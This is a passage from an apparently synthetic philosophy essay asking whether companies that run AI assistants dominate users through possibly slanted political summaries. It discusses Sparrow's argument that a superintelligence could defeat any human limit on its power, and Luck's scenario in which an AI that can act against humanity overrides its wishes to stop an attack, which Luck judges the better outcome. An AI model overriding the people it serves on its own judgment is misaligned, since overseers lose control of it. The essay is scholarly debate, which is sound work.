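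Ordinary users may judge bias differently from the companies' models. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Perceiving a slant doesn't prove there is one, and the study tested older models. But Pettit's early standard gives users' own judgements more weight than either company's main score does.

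Grok 4's score shows most clearly why a bias test isn't a form of control. Four months before Anthropic published its results, users caught the model looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Its later score of 96% may well be accurate, and xAI may have fixed the problem, but xAI could still change the model's settings the next day. A test would give users control only if a bad result obliged the operator to act, and no outsider can currently impose that obligation based on either company's test.

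### Laws and the White House accord

Law can provide an enforcer outside the company, which these voluntary measures lack. The strongest example is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power assistants. It can demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

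The Act's coverage of slanted answers is much narrower. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That might cover a deliberate campaign of false statements about a national referendum, but probably not a summary that gives the case against a water lease half a line. Companies with the most powerful models must also manage "systemic" risks, but slanted answers about one town's waterworks are far too small in scale to count.

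The Act also lists systems intended to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, but the duties for systems on that list have not yet taken effect. An operator could argue that its assistant is a general tool with no such purpose. A user in Europe can complain to a national authority if she thinks someone has broken the Act, but she can't make the Commission investigate her summary.

Operators can't repeal state audit laws such as Illinois SB 315, which provide an outside examiner. How much these laws help the voter depends on what auditors have to examine. An auditor who checks only a company's precautions against catastrophic accidents could approve an operator whose assistant slants every ballot summary. An audit that compared the assistant's instructions with the operator's published promises would add an independent check to rules that now have none.

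The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than either kind of law. The Associated Press reported that leading technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Since the accord is voluntary, a company can abandon it without breaking the law, and a user can't sue to enforce it.

American operators face political pressure over slanted answers, but it comes mainly from people with more influence than ordinary voters. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. His accusation followed President Trump's order on what federal agencies may buy. An official who can threaten a company's sales can contest its decisions, but that doesn't give ordinary users control. If the official got his way, users might just be dominated by him as well as by the company.

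Premise 4 is therefore true of the voter by both of Pettit's standards. Nothing forces the operator to track what its users say they want from a summary, and she has no equal share in setting or challenging its instructions. By Lovett's standard, whether the premise is true depends on the kind of interference. In Europe, public rules with an outside enforcer now constrain the most flagrant manipulation, so the operator's power to engage in it is partly controlled. For a slight bias in a summary of a local lease, the only detailed rules are the operator's own, and the operator decides whether it has followed them.

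## Whether good behaviour removes the complaint

The voter's assistant gave her a fair summary, and its operator may never want it to do anything else. According to premise 5, uncontrolled power is domination even if its holder never misuses it. If that premise is false, an operator can rebut the charge of domination by showing that it has never misused its power. The fullest defence of the premise in writing about AI concerns a master far more powerful than any present company.

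### Sparrow's friendly master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, have since tried to work out how to make it friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that even if they succeeded, being a pet would be no more attractive, because a pet is free only for as long as its owner allows it.

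Suppose first that the AI interfered in people's lives only when doing so was in their interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

Since people can use AI as a tool for their own goals, Sparrow sees some merit in the suggestion that it could ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions, as an executive does for a legislature. But he thinks that power has to be "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if they aren't convinced, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case people could reason with it but not force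 it to give way.

A third possibility is an AI that will never want to act against humanity. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he maintains that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible, would leave people free. He doubts that anyone could constrain a superintelligence in this way, and he is unsure whether the result would still be an agent. He also warns that an AI with fixed motives might go on serving a mistaken idea of people's interests.

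Sparrow's last argument uses Pettit's eyeball test. In a republic, rich and poor citizens can look each other in the eye because neither has to grovel. For Sparrow, the test shows whether people feel dominated and, assuming they judge their relationships accurately, whether they are. People who lived alongside a superintelligence would fail the test. They would have a strong incentive to pander to the superintelligence, as dogs and cats do to the people who feed them, and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it would react.

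### From a master that could destroy people to one that advises them

Sparrow's argument has to be adapted to fit the voter, because the master in his argument is the AI itself and the voter's master is the company that runs it. Sparrow mentions such companies only in passing, when he suspects that research on friendliness suits some of its funders because they already have vast power over the people who use their products. Acting through a machine doesn't weaken the charge of domination against the company. The company can mislead the voter about a lease, but it can do much less to her than a superintelligence could, so if it dominates her, it does so to a much smaller degree.

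The biggest difference is that people can resist an operator. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to superintelligence and argues that institutional reform "loses its target" when domination comes from a gap in ability rather than from how an institution works. Central banks, by contrast, can be independent without dominating anyone, partly because legislators can change their mandate and occasionally do.

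Operators resemble central banks in this respect. The company's advantage over the voter comes from owning the settings and from the privacy of each conversation, and a legislature can address both. But the paper adds that a formal power to override isn't enough if nobody can use it in practice. A legislature that can't tell whether an assistant slants its answers about local ballots may be unable to use that power. Sparrow's reasoning therefore supports the more limited conclusion that even a friendly operator dominates its users until they have an effective way to stop it, which they could acquire.

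The eyeball test is harder to adapt. The voter easily passes Sparrow's version, since she neither fears the operator nor flatters it. But that version relies on people judging their relationships accurately, and in the autocomplete experiments, most people who saw biased suggestions thought the assistant was balanced. Pettit's own version depends only on whether people have *reason* to fear or defer, and someone can have a reason she doesn't know about.

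The voter has reason to be wary but no reason to defer to the operator, because pleasing it would not get her a fairer summary. The eyeball test works best on masters who reward good behaviour in their subordinates, and an operator that misleads people does not need to reward anyone. The test therefore gives the charge of domination less support than Pettit's definition does.

### Would a good God dominate people too?

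The philosopher Morgan Luck accepts much of Sparrow's reasoning but thinks it proves more than Sparrow wants. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should want no friendly super-AI to exist.
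4. So they should want no friendly super-AI to exist.

Premise 3 depends on the claim that even a friendly super-AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck then replaces the AI with God. If the argument still works, anyone who accepts it should hope that there is no God. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that there is one, so they would have to reject one of the premises.

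Luck brings God into the argument because philosophers of religion have spent well over a thousand years thinking about agents far more powerful than people, and because Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. Luck borrows his idea of God from Richard Swinburne, for whom God is all-powerful, all-knowing and free from every irrational influence. Such a being would be perfectly good, because it would know what was best and always do it. It would have to be able to intervene in the world, but need never do so.

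He then goes through Sparrow's reasons to see whether any of them applies to the AI but not to God.

- **Benevolence.** God would interfere only for good reasons. But Pettit counts paternalism as domination when someone imposes their own view of another person's interests, and people have no more control over God than over a super-AI.
- **Consultation.** God might consider people's preferences before, say, flooding the world. They would still be unable to remove God from power.
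- **Limits on desire.** Sparrow suspected that an AI that couldn't want certain things would not be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. God can't want anything immoral or irrational, and philosophers don't usually think that this stops God from being an agent.
- **The eyeball test.** Nobody could meet God as an equal, so everybody would fail.

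Luck finds no relevant difference, so someone who wants God to exist needs a different reply to the argument. He suggests rejecting premise 1 and imagines two futures to show why. In both, a friendly super-AI helps humanity become so rich and decadent that humans decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against them, and it stops the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks it is clearly the better one.

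He concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while a good dominator remains able to step in when that is right. He doesn't think preventing a wrong always justifies the loss of freedom. It would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

Luck also draws on Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should be able to dominate their children. Removing every power that parents could abuse with impunity would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy, which matter more than freedom from domination. Gheaus wants parents to choose the least dominating arrangement that still provides these goods. Luck concludes that if a friendly super-AI would be bad, this would not be because it reduced people's freedom, provided it was the right kind of agent to do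 so. He isn't particularly confident that it would be.

This reply doesn't refute premise 5. Luck agrees that a perfectly good being would dominate anyone whose choices it could interfere with, and denies only that this would always be bad. The parallel also doesn't work against a republican who is content to hope that God doesn't exist.

His defence of being dominated is hard to extend to companies. Swinburne's God is good by definition, and Luck stipulates that the AI in his second future intervenes for the right reasons. Nobody can stipulate this about an operator. The examples in which domination looks welcome also involve atrocities or children, and Luck says that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. A town's decision about how to run its waterworks involves no atrocity and is made by adults. An operator that slanted its summaries to save residents from a bad lease would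 be more like a stranger who interrupts a parent's scolding.

Gheaus's standard is more useful here because it permits only as much power as the benefit requires. To correct mistakes, an operator needs to be able to change its assistant, but not secretly or without answering to anyone.

### An assistant that cannot slant its answers

Luck's point about limits on desire also creates a problem for his own parallel between AI and God. Sparrow said that people would be free if an AI could not want to act against their interests, but he doubted, among other things, whether such an AI would still be an agent. If Luck is right that it could be, then a God who can't want anything wrong may not dominate people either, unless doing right sometimes means acting against their interests, as it does in Luck's second future.

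The same idea is behind the best objection to applying premise 5 to assistants. Suppose an assistant cannot slant its answers. Its operator would then lack the power that a kindly master has but declines to use.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that domination persists unless external checks "remove or replace the interference option or put it cognitively off the menu". His one exception is an internal obstacle that disables someone in the way a deep-seated neurosis would. Good intentions aren't enough, and Lovett has argued that the powerful can't even reduce domination by regulating themselves.

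Suppose a man has the spare key to his neighbour's flat. If he has merely resolved never to use it, she is still in his power. But if a severe phobia keeps him from ever leaving his own flat, she isn't, at least until he recovers or gives the key to someone else.

A model might have an incapacity of this kind if its operator trained it so thoroughly to give balanced answers that no instruction would make it do otherwise. Ordinary models lack this incapacity, since researchers have repeatedly made them favour one side with a few written instructions, but the republican argument doesn't rule out a model that has it.

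But the master is the operator rather than the model. The operator can retrain the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or replace it with a different one under the same name. A slaveholder whose overseer is incapable of cruelty can still hire another overseer. The domination would end only if the operator were also unable to retrain, replace or re-instruct the assistant.

A company can put itself in this position for a particular copy of a model. If the voter downloads the model and runs it on her own computer without automatic updates, the company can't alter that copy afterwards, though it might already have interfered by deliberately building in a slant.

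The incapacity doesn't have to cover accidental slants, because a frozen model that happened to be slanted towards privatisation would mislead its users without putting them under anyone's power.

A slanted model that nobody could change would also go on misleading the people who rely on it, because nobody could correct it. This is a milder version of Sparrow's worry about fixed motives. An operator removes a slant by the same means it could use to add one, so it has a respectable reason to keep that ability. If it does keep it, it needs some outside check to avoid dominating people.

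Suppose an operator has made itself unable to slant the answers it gives a voter but can't prove it. On Pettit's definition it doesn't dominate the voter, because it has no capacity to interfere. On Lovett's earlier standard it does, because everyone concerned must know about the constraint. Pettit's definition seems right about whether the power exists, but this is little help to the voter, who can't tell this operator from one that is lying. An operator could also show auditors a model that can't slant its answers and give the public another one. Its users would then feel safe while it still had power over them.

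### Lang and Queloz on personal advisers

The philosophers Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz have argued about a design meant to exclude outside influence. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) proposes AI advisers that help people live by their own values rather than by a doctrine the makers chose. An adviser would build one model of its user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap. If an aspiring vegetarian asked whether to eat a meat dish cooked by a generous host, the adviser would compare the two models before answering.

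The difficulty comes when the user says she no longer holds one of her values. She may have changed her mind, the adviser may have misunderstood her, or she may be giving in to temptation. Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser owe each other reasons. The adviser can't veto her decisions, but it can refuse to revise its picture of her until she explains the change, and it expects a fuller explanation if the change is sudden and large. Lang thinks this would protect users from having someone else's values imposed on them.

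Queloz had already criticised personalised moral advisers in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), on the grounds that truth isn't systematic. Lang reports Queloz's objection that such an adviser tries to predict something the user has to decide. A prediction of how a voter will vote, for example, can't replace her own decision. Lang answers that co-reasoning leaves the decision with her.

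Queloz's later criticism, in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), was political. It drew on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest goods. Queloz feared that someone might use these advisers to manipulate people where power is unequal. Two parties can exchange reasons on formally equal terms while one is much stronger. If a user disputes the adviser's account of what she really values, it can tell her that she "felt differently on these 132 prior occasions" and that her present view is an outlier. Queloz grants that this doesn't make the adviser right, but its superhuman recall gives it an authority she may find hard to resist.

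Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that once an adviser has a user, it should have "a single intake valve" that admits only what she tells or gives it. Outsiders could then influence her only through the basic commitments any adviser needs, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change. Lang suggested that developers might disclose some of these commitments. He acknowledged that it would be hard to verify that an adviser was not a "Trojan horse" for someone else's values, but treated this as a separate problem.

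The closed design is a practical version of the built-in incapacity, and it has the same weakness. It restricts what goes into the adviser, but the company still has power over the adviser unless it has also given up the ability to replace or update it. Lang says his blueprint should rule out interference if companies honour it, but a republican would regard it as only a promise, because companies can choose not to honour it.

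The design also suits questions about a person's own values better than public questions. An adviser that takes in only what the voter gives it can't tell her what is in the lease unless she supplies the document. If it looks up the lease for her, it is no longer limited to what she gives it, and other people determine what it finds.

Even the basic commitments leave developers with more influence than the comparison with logic suggests. Suppose the voter has always favoured public ownership but is leaning towards the lease this evening. Lang recommends that an adviser support by default the values a user has endorsed on reflection, so an adviser that followed this recommendation would question her before accepting the change. A developer with another theory could build one that welcomed the change immediately. The choice between the theories could affect her vote, even though neither is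 about water.

Lang answered the worry about superhuman recall by arguing that strong evidence *should* be hard to resist. If 30 of the user's closest friends and relatives produced as much evidence as the adviser did that her present view was an outlier, or if she found the same pattern in her own journal, she ought to take it seriously. He is right that being moved by good evidence isn't a loss of freedom. But no one controls all 30 friends, and she wrote the journal herself, whereas the adviser holds the whole record and selects the 132 occasions, perhaps from a thousand. Lang considers only how people should respond to evidence they think is reliable. He sets aside its source, which is where the operator's power lies. Queloz's worry would be much smaller if she could search the whole record herself.

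In the first paper, Lang also hoped that many separate personal advisers would be safer than one centralised system, and cited the philosopher Philipp Koralus. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) discusses nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. He argues that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone controls the AI centrally. If everyone got different nudges, they might share only a generic warning that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which would give the public no more control than cookie banners do. A company that supplies a million personal advisers still operates all of them, even if each gives different advice.

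Queloz proposed three political constraints on personal advisers. Preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers work by, and nobody should be able to use personalisation to escape certain civic burdens. He proposed the last because he fears that personal advisers will turn injustices into matters of self-improvement. For instance, a resident who can't afford her water bill might get a budgeting plan and never hear about the vote on the lease.

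Lang accepted that preventing domination takes priority. He also accepted public contestation, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz wants. He rejected the civic burdens, arguing that an adviser that pushed political beliefs on its user would no longer be personal, and that a politically minded user could use her adviser to expand her political awareness. His acceptance of public contestation matters because the public would have much less to contest if a closed design were enough to remove outside power.

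### Whether the powerful party's character counts

Republican theorists usually hold that a master's character doesn't affect whether he dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of dissent from this view, but only one could support the claim that an AI operator who behaves well does not dominate.

Melvin Rogers finds that nineteenth-century black American republicans such as David Walker and Maria W. Stewart objected to white Americans' attitudes as well as to their power. Laws can restrain people who hold others in contempt, but Rogers argues that laws alone can't repair a culture that denies black people's worth. He still thinks external checks are necessary, so an operator can't use his argument to show that good intentions are enough. His argument does identify a further complaint, which is that an operator that soothed its users because it thought them too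 foolish to judge a lease would be disrespecting them, even if a regulator kept it from doing any harm.

Ian Shapiro's examples are more helpful to operators. He imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the black children. Senator Joseph McCarthy had the same power over left-wing and right-wing Americans in the 1950s, but the left had far more reason to fear him. The bully seems to dominate only the black children. If so, whom a powerful party dominates depends partly on what it is disposed to do. An operator that slanted only its answers about immigration would then not dominate someone who asked about waterworks.

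Pettit can reply that all the children are in the bully's power, but the black children are much worse off because they are also likely to suffer interference. A white child who stood up for a black classmate would soon find out how much his own safety depended on the bully's goodwill.

London and Heidari give conduct an even larger role, treating domination as the opposite of assistance. A dominator shapes what someone does to suit his own goals, without regard to hers, whereas a helper wants her to achieve her own goals. Their example of domination through AI is the deliberate spread of misinformation in political campaigns. On this account, an operator that sincerely wants the voter to understand the lease is helping her. This fits ordinary speech, since people seldom say that someone dominates them by giving good advice. Corey Katz makes the related point that we might not call it European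 domination if Columbus had sailed around the Americas without ever landing.

But accounts of this kind, like Friedman's remedy, imply that the kindly slaveholder does not dominate his slaves. M. Victoria Costa notes that if domination required actual or attempted interference, a woman who avoided her husband's interference by ingratiating herself with him would not be dominated either. London and Heidari's concept usefully distinguishes good uses of power from bad ones, but it isn't a good guide to who is at whose mercy.

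A company's record may still matter in a smaller way. Thomas Wartenberg argued that past uses of power can affect a relationship long afterwards, as when an employee who has seen her boss fire others does whatever he says. Someone who remembers what Grok posted in 2025 may treat its answers with more caution than those of an assistant without such a history.

Even if character did count, it would be a weaker safeguard in a company than in a person. A person can be so reliably kind that cruelty hardly occurs to them, but a company can change its chief executive or owner in a day. The new leaders take over the assistant and its users, and they need not share the old leaders' scruples.

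### Accepting a power that dominates

Whether an arrangement is domination is a separate question from whether it is worth accepting. Even Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances do well to become an AI's pets, as long as they recognise that prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

The voter's choice differs from Sparrow's in a way that an analogy from Luck helps to explain. People board planes because they expect to arrive safely, though they know a few planes crash. If the *best* they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Sparrow sees superintelligence as a flight of this kind. For the voter, the best outcome is that she understands the lease and votes as she thinks right, and the power over her that she accepts in return is slight. She can reasonably use the assistant, much as someone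 who needs wages can reasonably work for a boss who could fire her at will. Neither gives up the right to ask for a check on that power by doing so.

Good behaviour can also make the power easier to accept than it should be. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* discusses legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of a "Choice Engine", an AI system that corrects for people's biases and steers them towards what it calculates they really want. The essay suggests that the greatest danger of such a system is that it works well. When a system is right often enough, overriding it starts to feel like pride, and people stop wanting to. If this happens with assistants, honest service will deepen the dependence that Hila expects reliable answers to create, and so increase the operator's power.

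Premise 5 therefore survives on the republican account. An operator's good conduct gives the voter a reason to use its assistant, but no control over the operator. She could do without that control only if the operator, too, were unable to interfere. Critics who measure freedom by the probability of interference reject the republican account and give great weight to a long record of good behaviour.

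## What accounts of freedom as non-interference say about the same cases

If freedom is the absence of interference, an operator that never slants an answer seems to take no freedom away. Republicans reply that a slave is plainly unfree even if a kindly master never interferes with him. This objection works against anyone who counts only actual interference, but the best rival account also counts some interference that is possible but never happens. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals have always counted a large class of such cases. They cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. A blocked branch line leaves a driver with fewer routes, even if she had no plans to take it.

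### Counting combinations of actions

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have worked out this account in most detail. They defend "pure negative" freedom, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), Carter imagines entering his neighbour's garden. A three-metre wall that he can't climb makes him unfree to enter. A two-metre wall that he could climb with huge effort doesn't, and neither does a credible threat to kill him if he walks through an open door.

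Carter holds that a person threatened with death for entering a place is still free to enter it, absurd as that sounds, because threats and offers both work by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 not to park in a certain space will usually influence a driver more than the threat of a $10 fine. If the threat made her unfree to park there, the offer would too, and few people who think of freedom as non-interference want to accept that the offer does.

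He makes the result easier to accept by distinguishing the freedom to do one particular thing from *overall* freedom, which depends on combinations of actions. Someone who can do only one of x, y and z has three sets of actions open to her, while someone who can do them in any combination has seven. A bandit who says "Your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep the money and free to walk away, but not to do both, so the threat does reduce her overall freedom.

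The same counting works for an assistant. Suppose the voter might ask her assistant for a leaflet against the water lease on Monday, for help with a letter to the council on Tuesday, and for an explanation of her water bill on Wednesday. If nothing prevents her, she can choose among seven combinations of one or more requests. If the assistant refuses to write the leaflet, she loses the four that include it. If it writes the leaflet but the operator then closes the account of anyone who asks for one, she loses the three that combine the leaflet with a later request. She loses them even if she never wants a leaflet, because the count depends on what the operator *would* do if she asked.

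Finally, Carter accounts for probability, because he thinks it would be very odd to call two people equally free if others are 99% certain to stop one of them and 1% certain to stop the other. For every combination of actions, he finds the probability that others would prevent it if the person tried it. He calls the sum of these probabilities her expected preclusion, and the higher it is, the less free she is overall. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the operator would close the voter's account, the three combinations add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to her total, compared with 0.03 if the chance is one in a hundred.

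On Carter's account, power that nobody uses matters only through the probability that somebody would use it. This is enough to make the slaves of most kindly masters unfree, as they are on the republican account. A master who lets his slave come and go would probably still send men after him if he left for good, which rules out many combinations of actions. The two accounts disagree only about a master who would never stop the slave from doing anything, and a critic of republicanism can say that such a man is a master in name only.

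Carter (2008) explains in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that he and Kramer were objecting to the republican account of what freedom is, not to the policies that republicans recommend. Their objection was that republicans had no adequate reason to reject the negative account.

### Slanted answers that prevent nothing

If only prevention counts, a slanted summary usually doesn't take away any freedom. Carter distinguishes knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* one can do it. Kramer imagines a woman in a locked room whose door will open only if she types the right 200 digits. Whoever keeps the code from her makes her unfree to leave. But if someone tricks her into thinking an unlocked door is locked, she is still free to leave, because she would succeed if she tried. For the same reason, Carter thinks advertising and emotive political propaganda affect what people are inclined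 to do but don't make them unfree to do anything.

The voter can still vote no if the assistant buries the case against the lease in its summary or lies about how long the lease runs. She would even be free to speak at a public hearing that the assistant had hidden from her, since she lacks only the knowledge that it exists. But if the assistant gave her the wrong date for the vote and she had no other way to find out the right one, she would be unfree to vote, because she would turn up on the wrong day and fail.

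Carter doesn't require an obstacle to be intentional, so giving someone a wrong date would reduce her freedom even if it was an honest mistake. Pettit would not call the mistake interference. In this one respect, Carter's account is stricter with operators than Pettit's republican one.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge is not very firm. Carter grants that knowing a train's final destination can be part of knowing how to catch it. Someone could similarly argue that the voter wants to vote for lower bills and doesn't know how to unless she knows that the company can raise its prices every year. Carter could answer that he counts particular physical actions at particular times, and that marking the "no" box is the same action whatever she hopes to achieve. That answer is consistent, but it makes his measure a poor guide to public reasoning, where the difficulty is understanding the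 options.

Other defenders of non-interference don't have to accept this result. Pettit says that Berlin broadly supports the wider notion of interference, which includes misrepresentation, and that Carter and Kramer reject it. The most plausible rival account of assistants therefore combines Berlin's wider notion with Carter's use of probabilities.

### A hundred questions a year

Suppose the voter asks her assistant 100 questions about public matters every year. Three possible operators have the same power over the answers but differ in how likely they are to slant each one. If that probability is *p*, she should expect 100 × *p* slanted answers a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

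| Chance of slanting each answer | Expected slanted answers a year | Chance of at least one | Republican verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | over 99.99% | Domination |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% | Domination |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Domination |

If freedom is non-interference, she becomes freer with each step down the table, and in the bottom row she has lost no freedom. Republicans reach the same verdict in every row, as long as the operator in the bottom row *could* slant its answers, even though it never will. They still consider some of the operators worse than others, since Pettit agrees that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely. The two accounts disagree about whether she still has a complaint when the probability of interference is zero.

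In the table, each answer has an independent chance of being slanted, but an operator may well make one decision and apply it to every answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it slants all 100 answers and a 99% chance that it slants none. She should still expect one slanted answer a year on average, but her chance of a year without any rises from 37% to 99%. If we weigh combinations as Carter does, this arrangement leaves her freer, because she is much more likely to get through any long series of questions without a slanted answer. Many people would still find it more frightening. This is surely partly because the damage would be so much greater, but it may also be because a single decision could cause it, which is a fact about the operator's power.

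### Whether flattery can make someone free

Pettit's main argument against measuring freedom by probability builds on one of Berlin's. Berlin denied that freedom means being able to do what one happens to want, because a prisoner could then free himself by ceasing to want to leave. He held that a free person needs every door to be open, including the ones she doesn't intend to use. Pettit adds that if she were free whenever a friendly doorkeeper left the doors open, she could free herself by flattering him. He finds this just as absurd and concludes that a free person must have no such doorkeeper.

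On Carter's measure, a slave who has to flatter his master in order to go out is less free than his master or anyone else who needs nobody's goodwill, even if the flattery works. He can flatter his master and go out, but he can't refuse to flatter him and still go out. He has lost that combination of actions and all the larger ones that contain it.

If a single compliment won the master over for life, many more combinations of actions would be open to the slave, and critics would have to say that he had become freer. An example from Carter makes this less strange. Someone who buys an airline ticket becomes free to board the plane, because the staff would otherwise stop her, but she can't both board and keep the money. A critic can say that the slave has similarly gained freedom by giving up his dignity.

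This answer removes the absurdity, but it doesn't fully explain why the slave would resent the transaction. He might well think he shouldn't have had to win anyone over, however easily he did it. A republican can explain this by saying the decision was never the master's to make, while a critic has to appeal to something other than freedom, such as equality or respect.

The argument applies less to the voter, who has nothing to gain from flattering her operator, than to people with access to the company. Suppose the manager of the campaign against the lease befriends the operator's executives, which makes a slant against her side less likely. On the non-interference account, she has made residents who oppose the lease a little freer. A republican would say that they now depend on her friendship with the executives as well as on the company.

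### When nobody knows the probability

An account that rests on probabilities is hard to use if nobody knows them. The voter would need to check dozens of answers to rule out even a fairly high rate of slanting, and start again after every update. She can't tell which row of the table describes her. Her ignorance doesn't in itself make her less free on this account, because expected preclusion depends on what the operator would do, not on what she believes.

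She can still make a rough estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that the operator never slants anything and a 5% chance that it slants one in ten of the 100 answers she gets each year. She should then expect 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 slanted answers a year. Normally a good record would lower the 5%. But if she wouldn't recognise a slanted answer, both kinds of operator would look the same to her, and even a thousand answers that seemed fair wouldn't change her estimate.

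The non-interference account appeals to operators mainly because it counts good behaviour in their favour, but that behaviour counts only if someone can observe it. Defenders of non-interference therefore have their own reason to want outside tests of assistants and public records of changes to the settings. Carter's view gives them another reason. He thinks freedom is valuable partly because people can't predict what they will want or believe in future, so the voter has a reason to care about slants on questions she hasn't yet thought of asking.

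If reliable monitoring showed that an operator almost never slanted its answers and was very unlikely to start, a defender of non-interference could stop worrying, but a republican would still want someone to have the power to make the operator stop if it did start.

Defenders of non-interference and republicans would also spend money differently. For someone who asks 100 questions a year, a check that cut the rate of slanted answers from 0.10 to 0.01 would prevent nine of them, and one that cut it from 0.01 to 0.001 would prevent fewer than one. If the two checks cost the same, a defender of non-interference might pay for the first and not the second. A republican would ask in both cases whether the check gave users any control over the operator. While the true rate is unknown, both have good reason to want someone outside the company to measure it.

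### Whether everyone dominates everyone

Non-domination also has problems, the best-known of which is Dowding's coalition problem. If people dominate someone whenever they could stop her by acting together, nobody can be free.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Pettit argued in 2011 that a group dominates only if it is organised well enough to act as an agent. A professor's students, for example, would be such a group only if they had agreed beforehand to drive him out under some condition, such as his setting another surprise quiz.

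Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that republicans can't consistently give this answer. They say that a government dominates its citizens unless the citizens have the power to resist it. But the citizens aren't organised as a group agent either. Protesters who take to the streets after some outrage can act together without having agreed on anything beforehand. Simpson calls such people a team. If a team's power is real enough to restrain a government, it is also real enough to crush any single citizen. Republicans therefore need the people to have this power against the government but lack it against individuals, which he thinks is a contradiction.

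In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit describe the charge as a clash between two requirements. The law must robustly protect each individual, and the people as a team must control the state that makes the law. Republicans try to show in two ways that these requirements are compatible.

Lovett distinguishes merely possible teams from latent teams, whose members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who tells him to leave can expect the staff and the other diners to join in. Those people are a latent team, and they dominate him even before anyone speaks.

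Pettit relies on the difference between bodies that make plans and teams that only follow ready-made ones, as his lifesavers do. In a democracy, the people are a team that follows ready-made plans. The constitution gives them plans for electing representatives, challenging officials in court and protesting, but none for singling out a citizen to harm. Similarly, drivers jointly control whether they avoid collisions, because each follows the rules of the road and expects the others to, but they have no plan for attacking cyclists, so they don't jointly control whether to do that.

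Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who has criticised republicanism at length, replies that the people don't need a plan for harming anyone, because they could stop restraining the state and let it do the harm. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the state doesn't imply having one for ceasing to check it. Drivers, for example, follow the rules of the road but can't jointly decide to abandon them.

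The republican account also relies on probability, since whether diners are a latent team depends on how likely the others are to join in, which is a matter of degree. But it uses probability only to determine whether a group has a power at all, while Carter's measure also depends on how likely the group is to use that power. Even if the diners were an unusually gentle crowd who would probably leave the man alone, Lovett would still say that they dominate him.

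The coalition problem does little to help an operator, whose staff already act together. It is a bigger problem for whoever is supposed to check the operator. Pettit's answer to Kolodny works for a whole people, but a regulator is a small organisation that makes its own plans and can decide to ignore what an operator does. If a regulator could quietly let an operator slant its answers, users would be subject to the regulator's power as well as the operator's. So a republican has to ask who can overrule the regulator. The extent of the regulator's powers also matters, because a body that can only strike out an instruction has much less power over what people read than one that can write its own.

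### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

Kolodny also thinks that people's real objection to slavery and caste is to being set beneath another *person*, and that republicans have mistaken this complaint for one about freedom. His ideal is that nobody should be anyone else's inferior. As Pettit describes this ideal, people can be inferior because someone has power over them, because they have less power than others over third parties, or because others get more respect and consideration for no good reason.

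Inferiority of this kind differs from domination in ways that matter for the voter. It exists only if the stronger party uses or welcomes the difference in power, or the weaker one responds with fear or gratitude. It also holds only between individual people, since Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a company or a state. It is much less objectionable if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

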